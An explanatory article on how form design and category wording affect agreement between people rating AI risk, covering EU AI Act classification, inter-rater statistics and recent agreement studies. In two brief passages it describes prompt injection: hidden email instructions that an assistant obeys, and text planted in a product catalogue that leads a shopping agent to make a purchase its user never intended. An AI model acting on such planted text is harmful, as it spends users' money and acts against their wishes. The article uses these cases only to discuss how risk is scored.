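# How form design and category wording affect the reliability of human AI risk ratings

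## AI risk rating forms and what reliability means

An AI risk rating form is a document or online questionnaire that a person, called the rater, completes to place an AI system in a risk category, such as low, medium or high. It consists of instructions, questions, definitions, possible answers and a rule that turns the answers into a result. Raters work for software vendors, government departments, AI laboratories and security teams. They may rate a whole system, the model inside it or a single output.

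A company's duties depend on the risk category its AI system is given. It may have to put its hiring software through a formal assessment and enter it in a public register if the software is placed in one category, but only complete a few pages of paperwork if it is placed one category lower. It therefore matters whether two people would put the same system in the same category, and how much of the result comes from the form.

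### The main kinds of form

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known scheme that sorts AI by legal category. The Council of the EU, in *Artificial intelligence act*, describes four levels of risk. The law bans "unacceptable" uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high" risk uses, such as recruitment and lending. Providers of "limited" risk systems, such as chatbots, must be open with users about the AI. The law does not regulate "minimal" risk systems, such as spam filters and video games. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels because they do not consider limited risk a separate level.

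Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider (the company that develops a system or brings it to market) must work through a series of questions that amounts to a questionnaire, although the Act doesn't include one. A system is high-risk by default if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The provider can still take it out of the category if it poses no "significant risk of harm" and meets one of four conditions. One condition is that the system "is intended to perform a narrow procedural task". The other three cover systems that improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal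 data, stays high-risk regardless of the other answers.

Many legal duties depend on the item about narrow tasks. As the European Commission explains in *Scope and objectives*, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before selling it, run a quality management system and register the product in an EU database. An employer who uses the system must assign someone to oversee it and inform workers beforehand. The provider itself decides whether its product's task is narrow and procedural. If it decides that the task is, it only has to write down its reasoning, register the system and show the reasoning to any authority that asks.

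None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply to Annex III uses, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. There is still about a year to test whether providers classify recruitment tools alike before the duties apply to those tools.

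Other forms base the rating on likelihood and consequence. In the Australian government's AI impact assessment tool, an official assesses both for each risk on a list. The guidance page, *Inherent risk assessment*, words the item as "the likelihood and consequence of the risk occurring". The official looks up each pair of answers in a matrix to get a rating for that risk. The highest rating on the list becomes the overall rating, which is used in the tool's next stage, a threshold assessment. Officials who are uncertain, or who disagree with each other, should choose the higher rating. The designers evidently expected disagreement, and the rule is a sensible precaution, but it does not help two departments reach the same rating.

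AI laboratories rate their own models against capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one for biology and chemistry. Staff must judge whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which roughly means help beyond what they could get without the model. If it can, the model is at the "High" level and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. Test results inform the judgement, but someone still has to decide whether the assistance is "meaningful", and Anthropic has at times surveyed its own staff on a threshold question. Outsiders can rarely repeat the exercise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments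 rely on public information, which seldom includes exact test conditions. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

Finally, security teams score individual flaws, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general software standard that they also apply to AI products. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight multiple-choice items, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10, with 9 and above rated "critical". Teams use the score to decide what to repair first. One item, User Interaction, has two possible answers, "None" and "Required". Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant obeys them when its owner asks for a summary of the inbox. Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether asking for the summary counts as user interaction. Reviewers who grade harmful chatbot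 answers use a similar form with a shorter scale.

### An invented case: the applicant-ranking tool

An example shows where ratings diverge. A software company sells a warehouse operator a tool that ranks job applicants. For each vacancy, the tool reads about 400 CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and lists them for recruiters from highest to lowest score, twenty to a page. The tool rejects nobody, and recruiters can open any application, but they seldom go past the second page. The software company advertises the product as "a tool that organises incoming applications".

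The European Commission has published worked examples on recruitment, and two of them sit on either side of this case. A tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that recognises information in CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt, as a narrow procedural task. The invented tool scores and ranks, so it belongs on the high-risk side, and for a rater who knows about the scores the question is not very close. (The Commission's own reasoning has a slip in it. For the CV database it cites point (d) of the exemption rule, which is about preparatory tasks, when narrow procedural tasks are in point (a).)

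Such examples are meant to make classification uniform. The law required the European Commission to publish guidelines containing them by 2 February 2026, and the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May.

### From case to rating

Between the tool and its category lie five steps, and two raters can part at any of them.

1. The rater learns the facts. One has read the vendor's brochure. Another has sat with the recruiters and knows that page three might as well not exist. The brochure reader may not even know that there is a score.
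2. The rater reads the question. To one person a "narrow procedural task" is a task with few steps. To another it is a task with no influence on who gets the job. Neither reading is silly.
3. The rater judges. How far does the order of a list sway a recruiter who is free to ignore it? On the Australian form this turns into an estimate of how likely discrimination is, and people with identical facts will estimate differently.
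4. The rater picks a response. Two raters both expect trouble in about one vacancy out of ten. One ticks "unlikely" and the other "possible". They hold the same opinion and have given different answers.
5. A rule combines the responses. Seven "low" answers and one "high" come out as high under the Australian rule, because the highest rating wins. Under a rule that took the most common answer, the same eight ticks would come out as low.

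Survey researchers divide the answering of a question into much the same stages. Separating the stages is useful because the final category doesn't show how a rater reached it. If one rater chooses "high" and another "low", they may have had different facts, interpreted a phrase differently or merely had different habits with the word "unlikely". Matching ratings can also mislead, since a strict reading at the second step and a generous tick at the fourth may cancel out.

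Raters may also have a stake in the result. A vendor gains from a low risk category, and the AI Act leaves some room to reach one. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues note that neither the legislators nor the Commission has offered a method for calculating it. A provider who multiplies a small probability by a grave harm can get a low score, while one who considers severity first, as Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies, would not. They call the resulting temptation "risk hacking". It makes agreement between raters harder to interpret, because vendors might agree closely only because they share an incentive to rate risk low.

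### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent ratings of the same case remain when something that should not affect them changes, such as the rater, the date or the version of the form. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters, such as the vendor's lawyer and the warehouse's personnel manager, put the ranking tool in the same category. A rater who chose "medium" in March should also choose "medium" in June if neither the tool nor its use has changed. As an example of a change in the form, CVSS 4.0 split the answer "Required" into "Passive" and "Active", so a rater who switches to it from the previous version faces a different choice about the same flaw.

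A rater can be consistent without agreeing with other raters. Someone with firm, eccentric views will give the same answer every time and disagree with everybody else. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what varied between the ratings, such as the rater or the occasion. Statistics for agreement between raters must also account for the agreement that would happen by chance.

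Validity is how far a rating reflects the risk it is meant to measure, and a form can be perfectly reliable without it. If ten raters have only the vendor's brochure, and all read there that the tool organises incoming applications, all ten may tick "narrow procedural task", which classes the tool as exempt. They may give the same answer a month later. The raters would then agree completely both times, but by the Commission's own examples they would all be wrong, and adding more raters with the same brochure would not help.

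When a case has one right category, two raters who disagree cannot both be right. If pairs of raters disagree on 30% of cases, then at least 15% of all the ratings are wrong, and possibly far more, since pairs can also agree on a wrong answer. Reliability is therefore worth measuring even without an answer key, because it gives a minimum error rate. This argument assumes a single right category. Some disputes about AI risk are about how much a given harm matters, and there the two raters may both be reasonable, but their disagreement still leaves the company unsure which duties it has.

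### Different facts and different rules

Psychiatric researchers had the same trouble with diagnoses and learned to separate two sources of disagreement. Raters may have different facts about the case (an information difference) or apply different rules to the same facts (a criterion difference).

The rater who read the brochure and the one who sat with the recruiters have different information. Facts about how a tool is used in practice can determine its legal category. One of the European Commission's examples is a background-check tool whose output heavily influences who advances, even though human review is formally part of the process. A rater with only the written procedure would miss that influence, which is the fact that matters for the category. The gap between a laboratory's staff and outside assessors that Brundage and colleagues describe is also a difference in information, and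 rewording a threshold will not close it.

Now suppose both raters know everything about the ranking tool. One thinks a list that recruiters can overrule is only preparation for their decision, while the other thinks that deciding who appears on page one materially influences who gets hired. This is a criterion difference, so more facts will not make them agree, but a tighter definition or a good worked example might.

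To separate the two causes, one can give both raters the same file and ask them to rate again. Disagreement that disappears came from differences in information, and the rest comes from differences in criteria, plus some carelessness and ordinary variation in judgement. Any study that gives all its raters the same written description already includes this step, so its agreement figures are probably higher than the same people would reach at work, where each knows different things. The file has to be complete, though. If it omits how far down the list recruiters look, each rater will guess, and the raters will again be working from different information without anyone noticing.

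## How agreement between raters is measured

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of cases that two raters put in the same category. It is easy to calculate, but it includes agreement by chance. If both raters toss a coin for every AI system, heads for "high" and tails for "not high", they will agree on about half of the systems. If they chose at random among five categories, they would agree on about a fifth. A percentage from a two-category form is therefore not comparable with one from a five-category form, which is part of why *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) criticises percent agreement.

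Several measures subtract the agreement that raters would reach by chance. They estimate this chance agreement differently, and the differences matter most when one category is rare, as "high risk" often is.

### Kappa and rare categories

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, rate 100 AI systems from a catalogue of recruitment software, where high-risk products are common. Both call 45 systems high and 45 not high. They disagree on the other 10, of which Ana alone calls five high and Ben alone calls five high. They then rate 100 systems that a city council uses, mostly spam filters and translation tools. This time both call 2 systems high and 88 not high, and they disagree on the other 10, again with each rater alone calling five high.

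Percent agreement is 90% in both exercises, but Ben agrees with 45 of Ana's 50 high-risk ratings for recruitment products and 2 of her 7 high-risk ratings for council systems.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, brings out the difference. Cohen asked how often two raters would agree if each kept using the categories as often as before, but their answers had nothing to do with the cases. With the catalogue, Ana and Ben each say "high" half the time. By luck, both would say "high" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the systems and both would say "not high" for another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is the agreement they reached beyond that level, as a share of the most they could have reached:

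kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the catalogue this gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Each rater gives only 7% of the council's systems a "high" rating. If both raters assigned ratings at random at that rate, their expected agreement would be 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.870. Their actual agreement of 0.900 is only slightly higher, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), or about 0.23.

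Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Some of them think it shows a fault in kappa.

### A different model of chance

The statistician Kilem Gwet, a critic of kappa, gives an example in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Two raters judge whether 125 people have a certain trait. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other 7. That is 94% agreement, and Gwet would expect such raters to be highly reliable, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

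Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. He assumes that a rater knows the right answer for some cases and guesses the rest, choosing either category with equal probability. Two raters can then agree by chance only on cases where at least one of them guesses, and they do so half the time. The guesses can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two categories. If π is the average share of "high" answers, the estimated share of cases with a guess is 4π(1 − π), and chance agreement is half of that.

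For the council, π is 0.07, which implies a toss on about 26% of the systems and chance agreement of 13%. AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89. For the catalogue, chance agreement is 50% and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. (The estimate is rough. For the catalogue it implies a coin toss on every single system, which is hard to square with 90% agreement.)

| | Recruitment catalogue | City council |
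|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "high" | 45 | 2 |
| Only one rater says "high" | 10 | 10 |
| Both raters say "not high" | 45 | 88 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

So by kappa Ana and Ben did much worse with the council's systems, and by AC1 they did better.

There is a reasonable case for AC1. Cohen's model of chance is not realistic either, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls it an "always guess" model. Raters may put most cases in one category because most cases belong there, and kappa assumes they do so out of habit when it may be skill. AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa in simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026).

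The case against AC1 is stronger when the rare category is the important one. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, consider two raters who each answer "positive" for 90% of cases and disagree as often as those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11, and AC1 is 0.76. If Ana and Ben had each chosen seven of the council's systems at random and rated them high, their expected AC1 would have been about 0.85, close to the 0.89 they got by actually assessing the systems.

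A low kappa can mislead when the rare categories have no special importance. *Digital Tooth Colour Acquisition* compares two devices that measure tooth colour. For one colour scale, kappa was close to zero, although the devices picked the same shade for a quarter of the teeth and came within one shade for about half. Nearly all the teeth fell in a narrow band of light shades, so the agreement expected by chance was high. In a risk form, the rare categories matter because the form is mainly meant to find the few systems that need safeguards. In Gwet's example, one rater found the trait absent in two people and the other found it absent in five others. If "trait absent" meant "high-risk", the raters would not have agreed on a single high-risk case, despite 94% agreement overall. Kappa is therefore a better warning than percent agreement for AI risk forms, though it has problems too.

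One of these problems is that kappa can be higher when disagreement is systematic. Suppose Ana is stricter than Ben, and she alone rates all ten disputed council systems as high risk. Kappa then rises from 0.23 to 0.26, because raters with different habits would agree less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff reasonably count this against kappa. Kappa is also undefined when both raters put every case in the same category, while AC1 still has a value, as *ragR* (2026) notes. If neither rater found any high-risk systems at a council, AC1 would be 1, even though nobody would have learned whether the two could recognise one.

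### Credit for near misses

On a form with more than two categories, some disagreements are worse than others. "Low" against "medium" is a smaller disagreement than "low" against "high", but unweighted kappa treats both as complete disagreement. Cohen's weighted kappa, introduced in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses, and the analyst chooses how much.

That decision can greatly change the result. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed diagnoses of 149 Winnipeg patients by two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans. The four categories were certain, probable and possible multiple sclerosis, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 64 patients and neighbouring categories for another 64. Landis and Koch published three of the values below, and the linear and quadratic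 values can be calculated from their counts.

| How disagreements count | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Only exact matches count as agreement | 0.21 |
| Linear weights: two-thirds credit for one step apart, one-third for two | 0.38 |
| Quadratic weights: eight-ninths credit for one step apart, five-ninths for two | 0.52 |
| One step apart counts as full agreement | 0.60 |
| Only the line between "probable" and "possible" counts | 0.41 |

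All five come from the same diagnoses. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless its weights are reported, and a form's designer could make agreement look better by choosing quadratic weights.

Weights based on distance also suit legal categories badly. Under the EU AI Act, minimal and limited risk are one step apart, and so are limited and high risk, so these weights give both disagreements the same partial credit. But the step from limited to high risk brings far heavier duties than the step from minimal to limited, which might only require a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

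The last row of the table applies to a form where only one cutoff between categories matters. If treatment had started at "probable", the neurologists would have disagreed about whether to treat 38 patients. In 34 of those cases, the Winnipeg neurologist was the one who thought the disease at least probable. Most of the disagreement at that cutoff came from one doctor having a lower threshold than the other, which kappa does not show.

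### Several raters and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both rate every case. In a government department, a dozen officials may each rate a few systems, with some overlap. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works for any number of raters and does not need a full set of ratings, though each case must have at least two. It is based on disagreement:

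alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between all pairs of ratings of the same case. The expected disagreement is the average distance between ratings paired at random, regardless of case. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. For unordered categories, any two different answers are equally far apart, while for ordered categories, answers further apart on the scale count as a larger disagreement.

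Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Only 159 of the 200 possible ratings were available, but alpha can be calculated with missing ratings. It was 0.76 with the categories treated as ordered and 0.48 with them treated as unordered, because most of the disagreements were one step apart. Like weighted kappa, alpha is hard to interpret without knowing how the analyst defined the distance between categories.

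For Ana and Ben, alpha is 0.80 with the catalogue and 0.24 with the council, so rare categories affect it much as they affect kappa. Alpha does not rise if Ana is stricter than Ben, because it estimates chance agreement from all the answers pooled.

None of these statistics shows whether the raters worked independently. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement looks better than it should when raters discuss the instructions, settle doubts by consensus or share an interest in the outcome. If officials discuss a system before each fills in the form, their alpha will be high but will not predict how another department would rate the system.

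### The same order or the same level

Some forms, such as CVSS, produce a numerical score. The usual statistic for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The ICC is close to 1 when raters give similar scores to the same case and the cases differ widely from each other.

The ICC has several versions, and the choice matters because raters can rank cases alike without giving them the same level. Tinsley and Weiss, in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, use "reliability" for ranking cases alike and "agreement" for giving them the same level, though other fields use the words differently. Suppose Ana scores five systems 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and Ben scores them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. They rank the systems identically, and because Ben's scores are always two points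 higher, the version of the ICC that measures consistency is 1. The version that measures absolute agreement counts those two points as error and is 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha for numerical ratings is 0.40.

Whether the two-point gap between Ben and Ana matters depends on how the score is used. A security team that only wants to know which flaw to repair first could follow either rater. But if legal duties start at a score of 7, Ben's scores trigger duties for two systems and Ana's trigger none. A form with a threshold therefore needs the absolute-agreement version, and reporting only that "the ICC was 0.9" doesn't show whether the raters would agree about who has duties. Readers also need to know whether the figure describes one rater or an average of several, because the average is usually higher. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic that is easily confused with Krippendorff's alpha, ignores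 constant differences between raters, as the consistency version does.

The choice of cases affects the ICC too. A set that runs from spam filters to software for aiming weapons will spread the scores out and raise the ICC, even if the raters are no better at judging the cases in between.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Most people who test forms look up what value is good enough. The best-known scale is in Landis and Koch's paper on the neurologists. They labelled a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their one example.

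Other scales use different cutoffs. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* presents Landis and Koch's scale alongside one by Joseph Fleiss, which labels every kappa below 0.40 "poor" and every kappa above 0.75 "excellent". Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.23 for the council is therefore "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" on Fleiss's. Researchers often apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1 as well, which would make agreement on the same ratings "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to this practice and call it "whitewashing".

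Krippendorff's cut-offs are 0.80 for reliable data and 0.67 for data that can support tentative conclusions. They go back to a remark he made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He observed that correlations between coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when the reliability of the coding was below 0.80. That is a sensible concern for a researcher who needs to detect a pattern across a thousand newspaper articles despite coding errors. It has little relevance to a vendor who gets one rating for one product, because errors in rating other products will not cancel out an error in rating that one.

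A better way to set a cut-off is to estimate how many errors the disagreement would cause. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes how Duwe and Rocque tried this for a form that prison staff in Minnesota used to predict reoffending. By the usual rule of thumb, an ICC of 0.60 to 0.74 is "good" and 0.75 or more is "excellent". Duwe and Rocque estimated that, of the about 8,000 people the state releases each year, a form in the "good" range would misclassify over 1,000 more than automated scoring would. They proposed calling anything below 0.75 "poor" and reserving "excellent" for 0.95 and above. The same reasoning applies to AI risk ratings, though there is no reason to copy their numbers, which are about prisoners. Psychiatrists have also argued over how low a kappa they can accept, most recently for the diagnostic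 manual DSM-5.

### Agreement at the line that triggers duties

A company usually cares most about whether two raters would agree that the duties apply, and a single coefficient for the whole form can hide this. A more direct measure is the share of systems that both raters put above the line, out of all the systems that at least one of them put there. This share is 45 out of 55 (82%) for the catalogue and 2 out of 12 (17%) for the council.

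This figure has the advantage that easy cases cannot improve it. Suppose the council finds another 900 spam filters, and Ana and Ben call all of them "not high". Percent agreement rises to 99% and AC1 to 0.99, while kappa rises only slightly, to 0.28. The raters still agree on only 2 of the 12 systems that either of them would regulate. Anyone testing a form should therefore include many cases close to the line, such as applicant-ranking tools and CV databases, and report their results separately. If the form has four or five categories, the tester can merge the categories on each side of the line and recalculate kappa, as in the last row of the neurologists' table. Stating which rater was stricter also helps, because a constant difference in strictness needs a different fix from random disagreement.

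Such figures need confidence intervals because there are often few cases near the line. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, it would contain the true value about 95% of the time. The interval is about 0.68 to 0.92 for the catalogue's kappa of 0.80, and about −0.09 to 0.56 for the council's 0.23. Ana and Ben could therefore agree no better than chance, or they could agree moderately well. The interval for 2 out of 12 is roughly 5% to 45%. Only a dozen of the hundred systems provide much information about how the raters recognise high risk. The problem is worse in very small tests. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* reports that a coefficient of 0.50 from ten cases, two raters and two categories is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

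An interval is also more useful than knowing only that an alpha of 0.76, the value for the newspaper articles, falls between the conventional cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff used bootstrapping, redrawing pairs of ratings at random 10,000 times and recalculating alpha each time. The 95% interval was 0.71 to 0.81. They put the probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 at about 95%, and the probability that it was below 0.70 at about 1%.

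Even these intervals are usually too narrow for judging a form that many people will use. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes that the standard methods account for the random selection of cases but not of raters. If Ana and Ben trained together, a narrow interval around their kappa would be little evidence of how well a vendor's lawyer and a personnel manager who had never met would agree.

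## How closely raters of AI risk have agreed so far

Measured agreement on AI risk ranges from worse than chance to nearly perfect. The lowest figures come from psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, and the highest from experts who scored security threats to a payment system. The two groups' forms, cases and statistics differed, so the gap between their figures means little without details of each rating task.

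### Ratings of harm

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. Four language models had written 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight items, two about harm (how severe it could be and how likely) and six about quality, such as empathy and correctness. Every scale had detailed descriptions of its points, and the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

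The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The ICC for a single rater, counting constant differences between raters as error, was 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. It was highest for active listening (0.295) and lowest for whether the reply was clear about a chatbot's limits (0.087). Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the item.

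On the item about limits, one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Rater C said in an interview that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both had read the same replies, so they differed in the criteria they applied. Krippendorff's alpha for the item was −0.20, which means that two ratings of the same reply were further apart, on average, than two ratings picked at random from the whole set. A steady gap between raters is enough to cause this, because two ratings picked at random sometimes come from the same psychiatrist and then tend to match.

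Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that better measurement would not remove the disagreement. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second goes beyond the evidence. People who have to explain their ratings afterwards will usually find a coherent reason, and there was only one training session. If the form had specified whether a reply must call itself an AI, Raters A and C could have given the same score while still disagreeing about good practice.

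The psychiatrists' ratings varied most for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, where their average distance from the mean was 0.602 of a scale point. The figure was 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, so the claim that the psychiatrists diverged most on suicide and self-harm is nearly right. The lowest value was 0.461, for replies about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), so disagreement was probably slightly greater where a mistake could be fatal.

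The ICCs for the harm items may understate how well the raters agreed. Rater C averaged 4.73 out of 5 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, so this psychiatrist gave nearly all the replies similar scores, which by itself lowers the ICC. It is also unclear what a 5 meant. Jafari and colleagues describe 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best, but in discussing the results they treat a higher number as more harm. Rater C therefore judged nearly every reply either safe or dangerous, depending on which interpretation is correct. The direction of the scale does not affect the ICC if all three psychiatrists read it the same way, but if one of them reversed it, that alone could explain much of the disagreement.

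Scores for severity and likelihood correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished the two. If officials who use the Australian government's risk matrix also score both from one overall impression, the second score adds very little information.

Members of the public also made few distinctions. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,400 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States (the paper gives both 1,421 and 1,413). Each person read one-sentence descriptions of four AI systems, drawn at random from 48. Under the AI Act, 12 of the 48 are minimal risk, such as a tool that summarises books, 26 are high risk, such as one that grades exams, and 10 are prohibited, such as one that infers students' emotions during class. Participants rated how much risk each system posed to 13 rights and values, on a scale from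 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate risk) to 6 (extreme risk).

Average ratings were close to the middle of the scale, from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for the protection of personal data. The widest gap between any two of the Act's risk levels was 0.67 points, between prohibited and minimal-risk systems on personal liberty. According to Lima and colleagues, people who assessed risk as the Act does would have given prohibited systems about 6, high-risk systems 3 to 5 and minimal-risk systems 0 to 2. For ten of the 13 rights and values, the difference between prohibited and high-risk systems was not statistically significant. Most participants wanted regulation short of a ban, even for the systems that the Act prohibits.

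The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because the Act has no numerical scale, and they had to rate every system against all 13 rights and values, even though a tool that reads students' emotions has no particular relevance to the environment. Lima and colleagues also suggest that people may have pictured different applications when they read the same short description, which would be an information difference. Still, the gaps were small even for liberty and equality, where one would expect the Act's prohibitions to stand out. The averages do not show how much individuals agreed, since a mean of 3 can come from everyone choosing 3 or from half choosing 0 and half choosing 6.

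### Scores built from many small answers

Agreement was much higher on threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI agents shop and pay on their users' behalf. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 such threats. In one, an attacker plants text in a product catalogue so that the shopping agent prepares a purchase its user never intended. One rater scored all 48 threats with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which extends CVSS to AI agents. Eight other people from universities and industry then scored 25 of them by the same rules.

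For each threat, a rater answered 21 questions. Eleven came from CVSS, and the other ten were about the agent, such as how autonomously it acts, and were answered with 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers calculated a score from the answers and looked up its severity band, so raters never had to choose between "medium" and "high". The questionnaire also specified how the payment system was set up, so raters didn't have to guess. Everyone rated the same five threats plus ten others, for a total of 120 ratings. The severity band matched the first rater's in 111 of them, or 92.5%.

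A match here means only that a rater agreed with the first rater, who may have been wrong. The match rate could also be high simply because most threats fall in the same band. Only eight of the 48 threats reach the High band, which starts at 7.0, so at least 17 of the 25 in the sample were lower. Four of the eight High threats were among the five that everyone rated, so between 32 and 48 of the 120 ratings were of High threats, depending on how many of the other four were in the sample. Someone who called every threat Medium would therefore have matched the first rater at most 88 times, or 73%. The eight raters did clearly better than that, so the shared band explains only part of their agreement.

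Partial credit for near misses helps explain the highest statistic, an AC2 of 0.984. AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives this credit. With the quadratic weights that Aviv and colleagues chose, two ratings one band apart on a five-band scale get fifteen-sixteenths of full credit. AC2's estimate of chance agreement is also low when one band dominates, as AC1's was for the city council's systems. Aviv and colleagues point out the effect of the partial credit and also report Krippendorff's alpha, again with quadratic weights, as 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98). Alpha is the better guide here, but its interval is wide enough to include both mediocre and excellent agreement.

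The line at 7.0 mattered in practice because Aviv and colleagues built demonstration attacks only for the High threats. When either the first rater or the later rater put a threat in the High band, both did so at least 72% of the time. That minimum assumes that there were only 32 ratings of High threats and that all nine mismatches came from raters who scored one of those threats lower. The comparable figure for Ana and Ben's council systems was 17%. The 72% rests mostly on four threats, so it would be unwise to expect the same agreement elsewhere.

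All these figures measure agreement on the bands, and raters can reach the same band while differing on several of the 21 answers. Aviv and colleagues averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the ten agent answers and multiplied the result by 0.97. A half-point change in one agent answer moves the score by only about 0.24, while the Medium band is three points wide. Near a boundary, though, a change that small can move a threat into a different band. The planted-text threat scored 7.2, and lowering one agent answer by half a point would make it 6.9, which is Medium. The 92.5% is more impressive because the sample deliberately included threats near this boundary.

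### Evidence in files and legal text

If raters disagree because harm is partly a matter of opinion, they should agree more when they only have to check what a document contains. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors look for 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM, and score each control from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). The assessors could consult only listed file types in a frozen copy of each project. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%), and their scores were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Kappa was 0.41 unweighted, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

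The individual scores published by Huang and colleagues make the result look weaker. In nine of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a 0, the score for a control with no visible evidence. At least one assessor found evidence in the remaining 21 cases, and the two agreed on only nine of those. Seven of the 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score, so the assessors differed about whether there was any evidence of the control. Neither was consistently stricter, since one gave the higher score five times and the other seven.

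Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have little effect on the final assessment, because nearly all of them are of only one level. I am more cautious, because under their rules an attack gets the highest feasibility level if even one core defence against it scores 0.

 A single level on a single control can therefore change the result.

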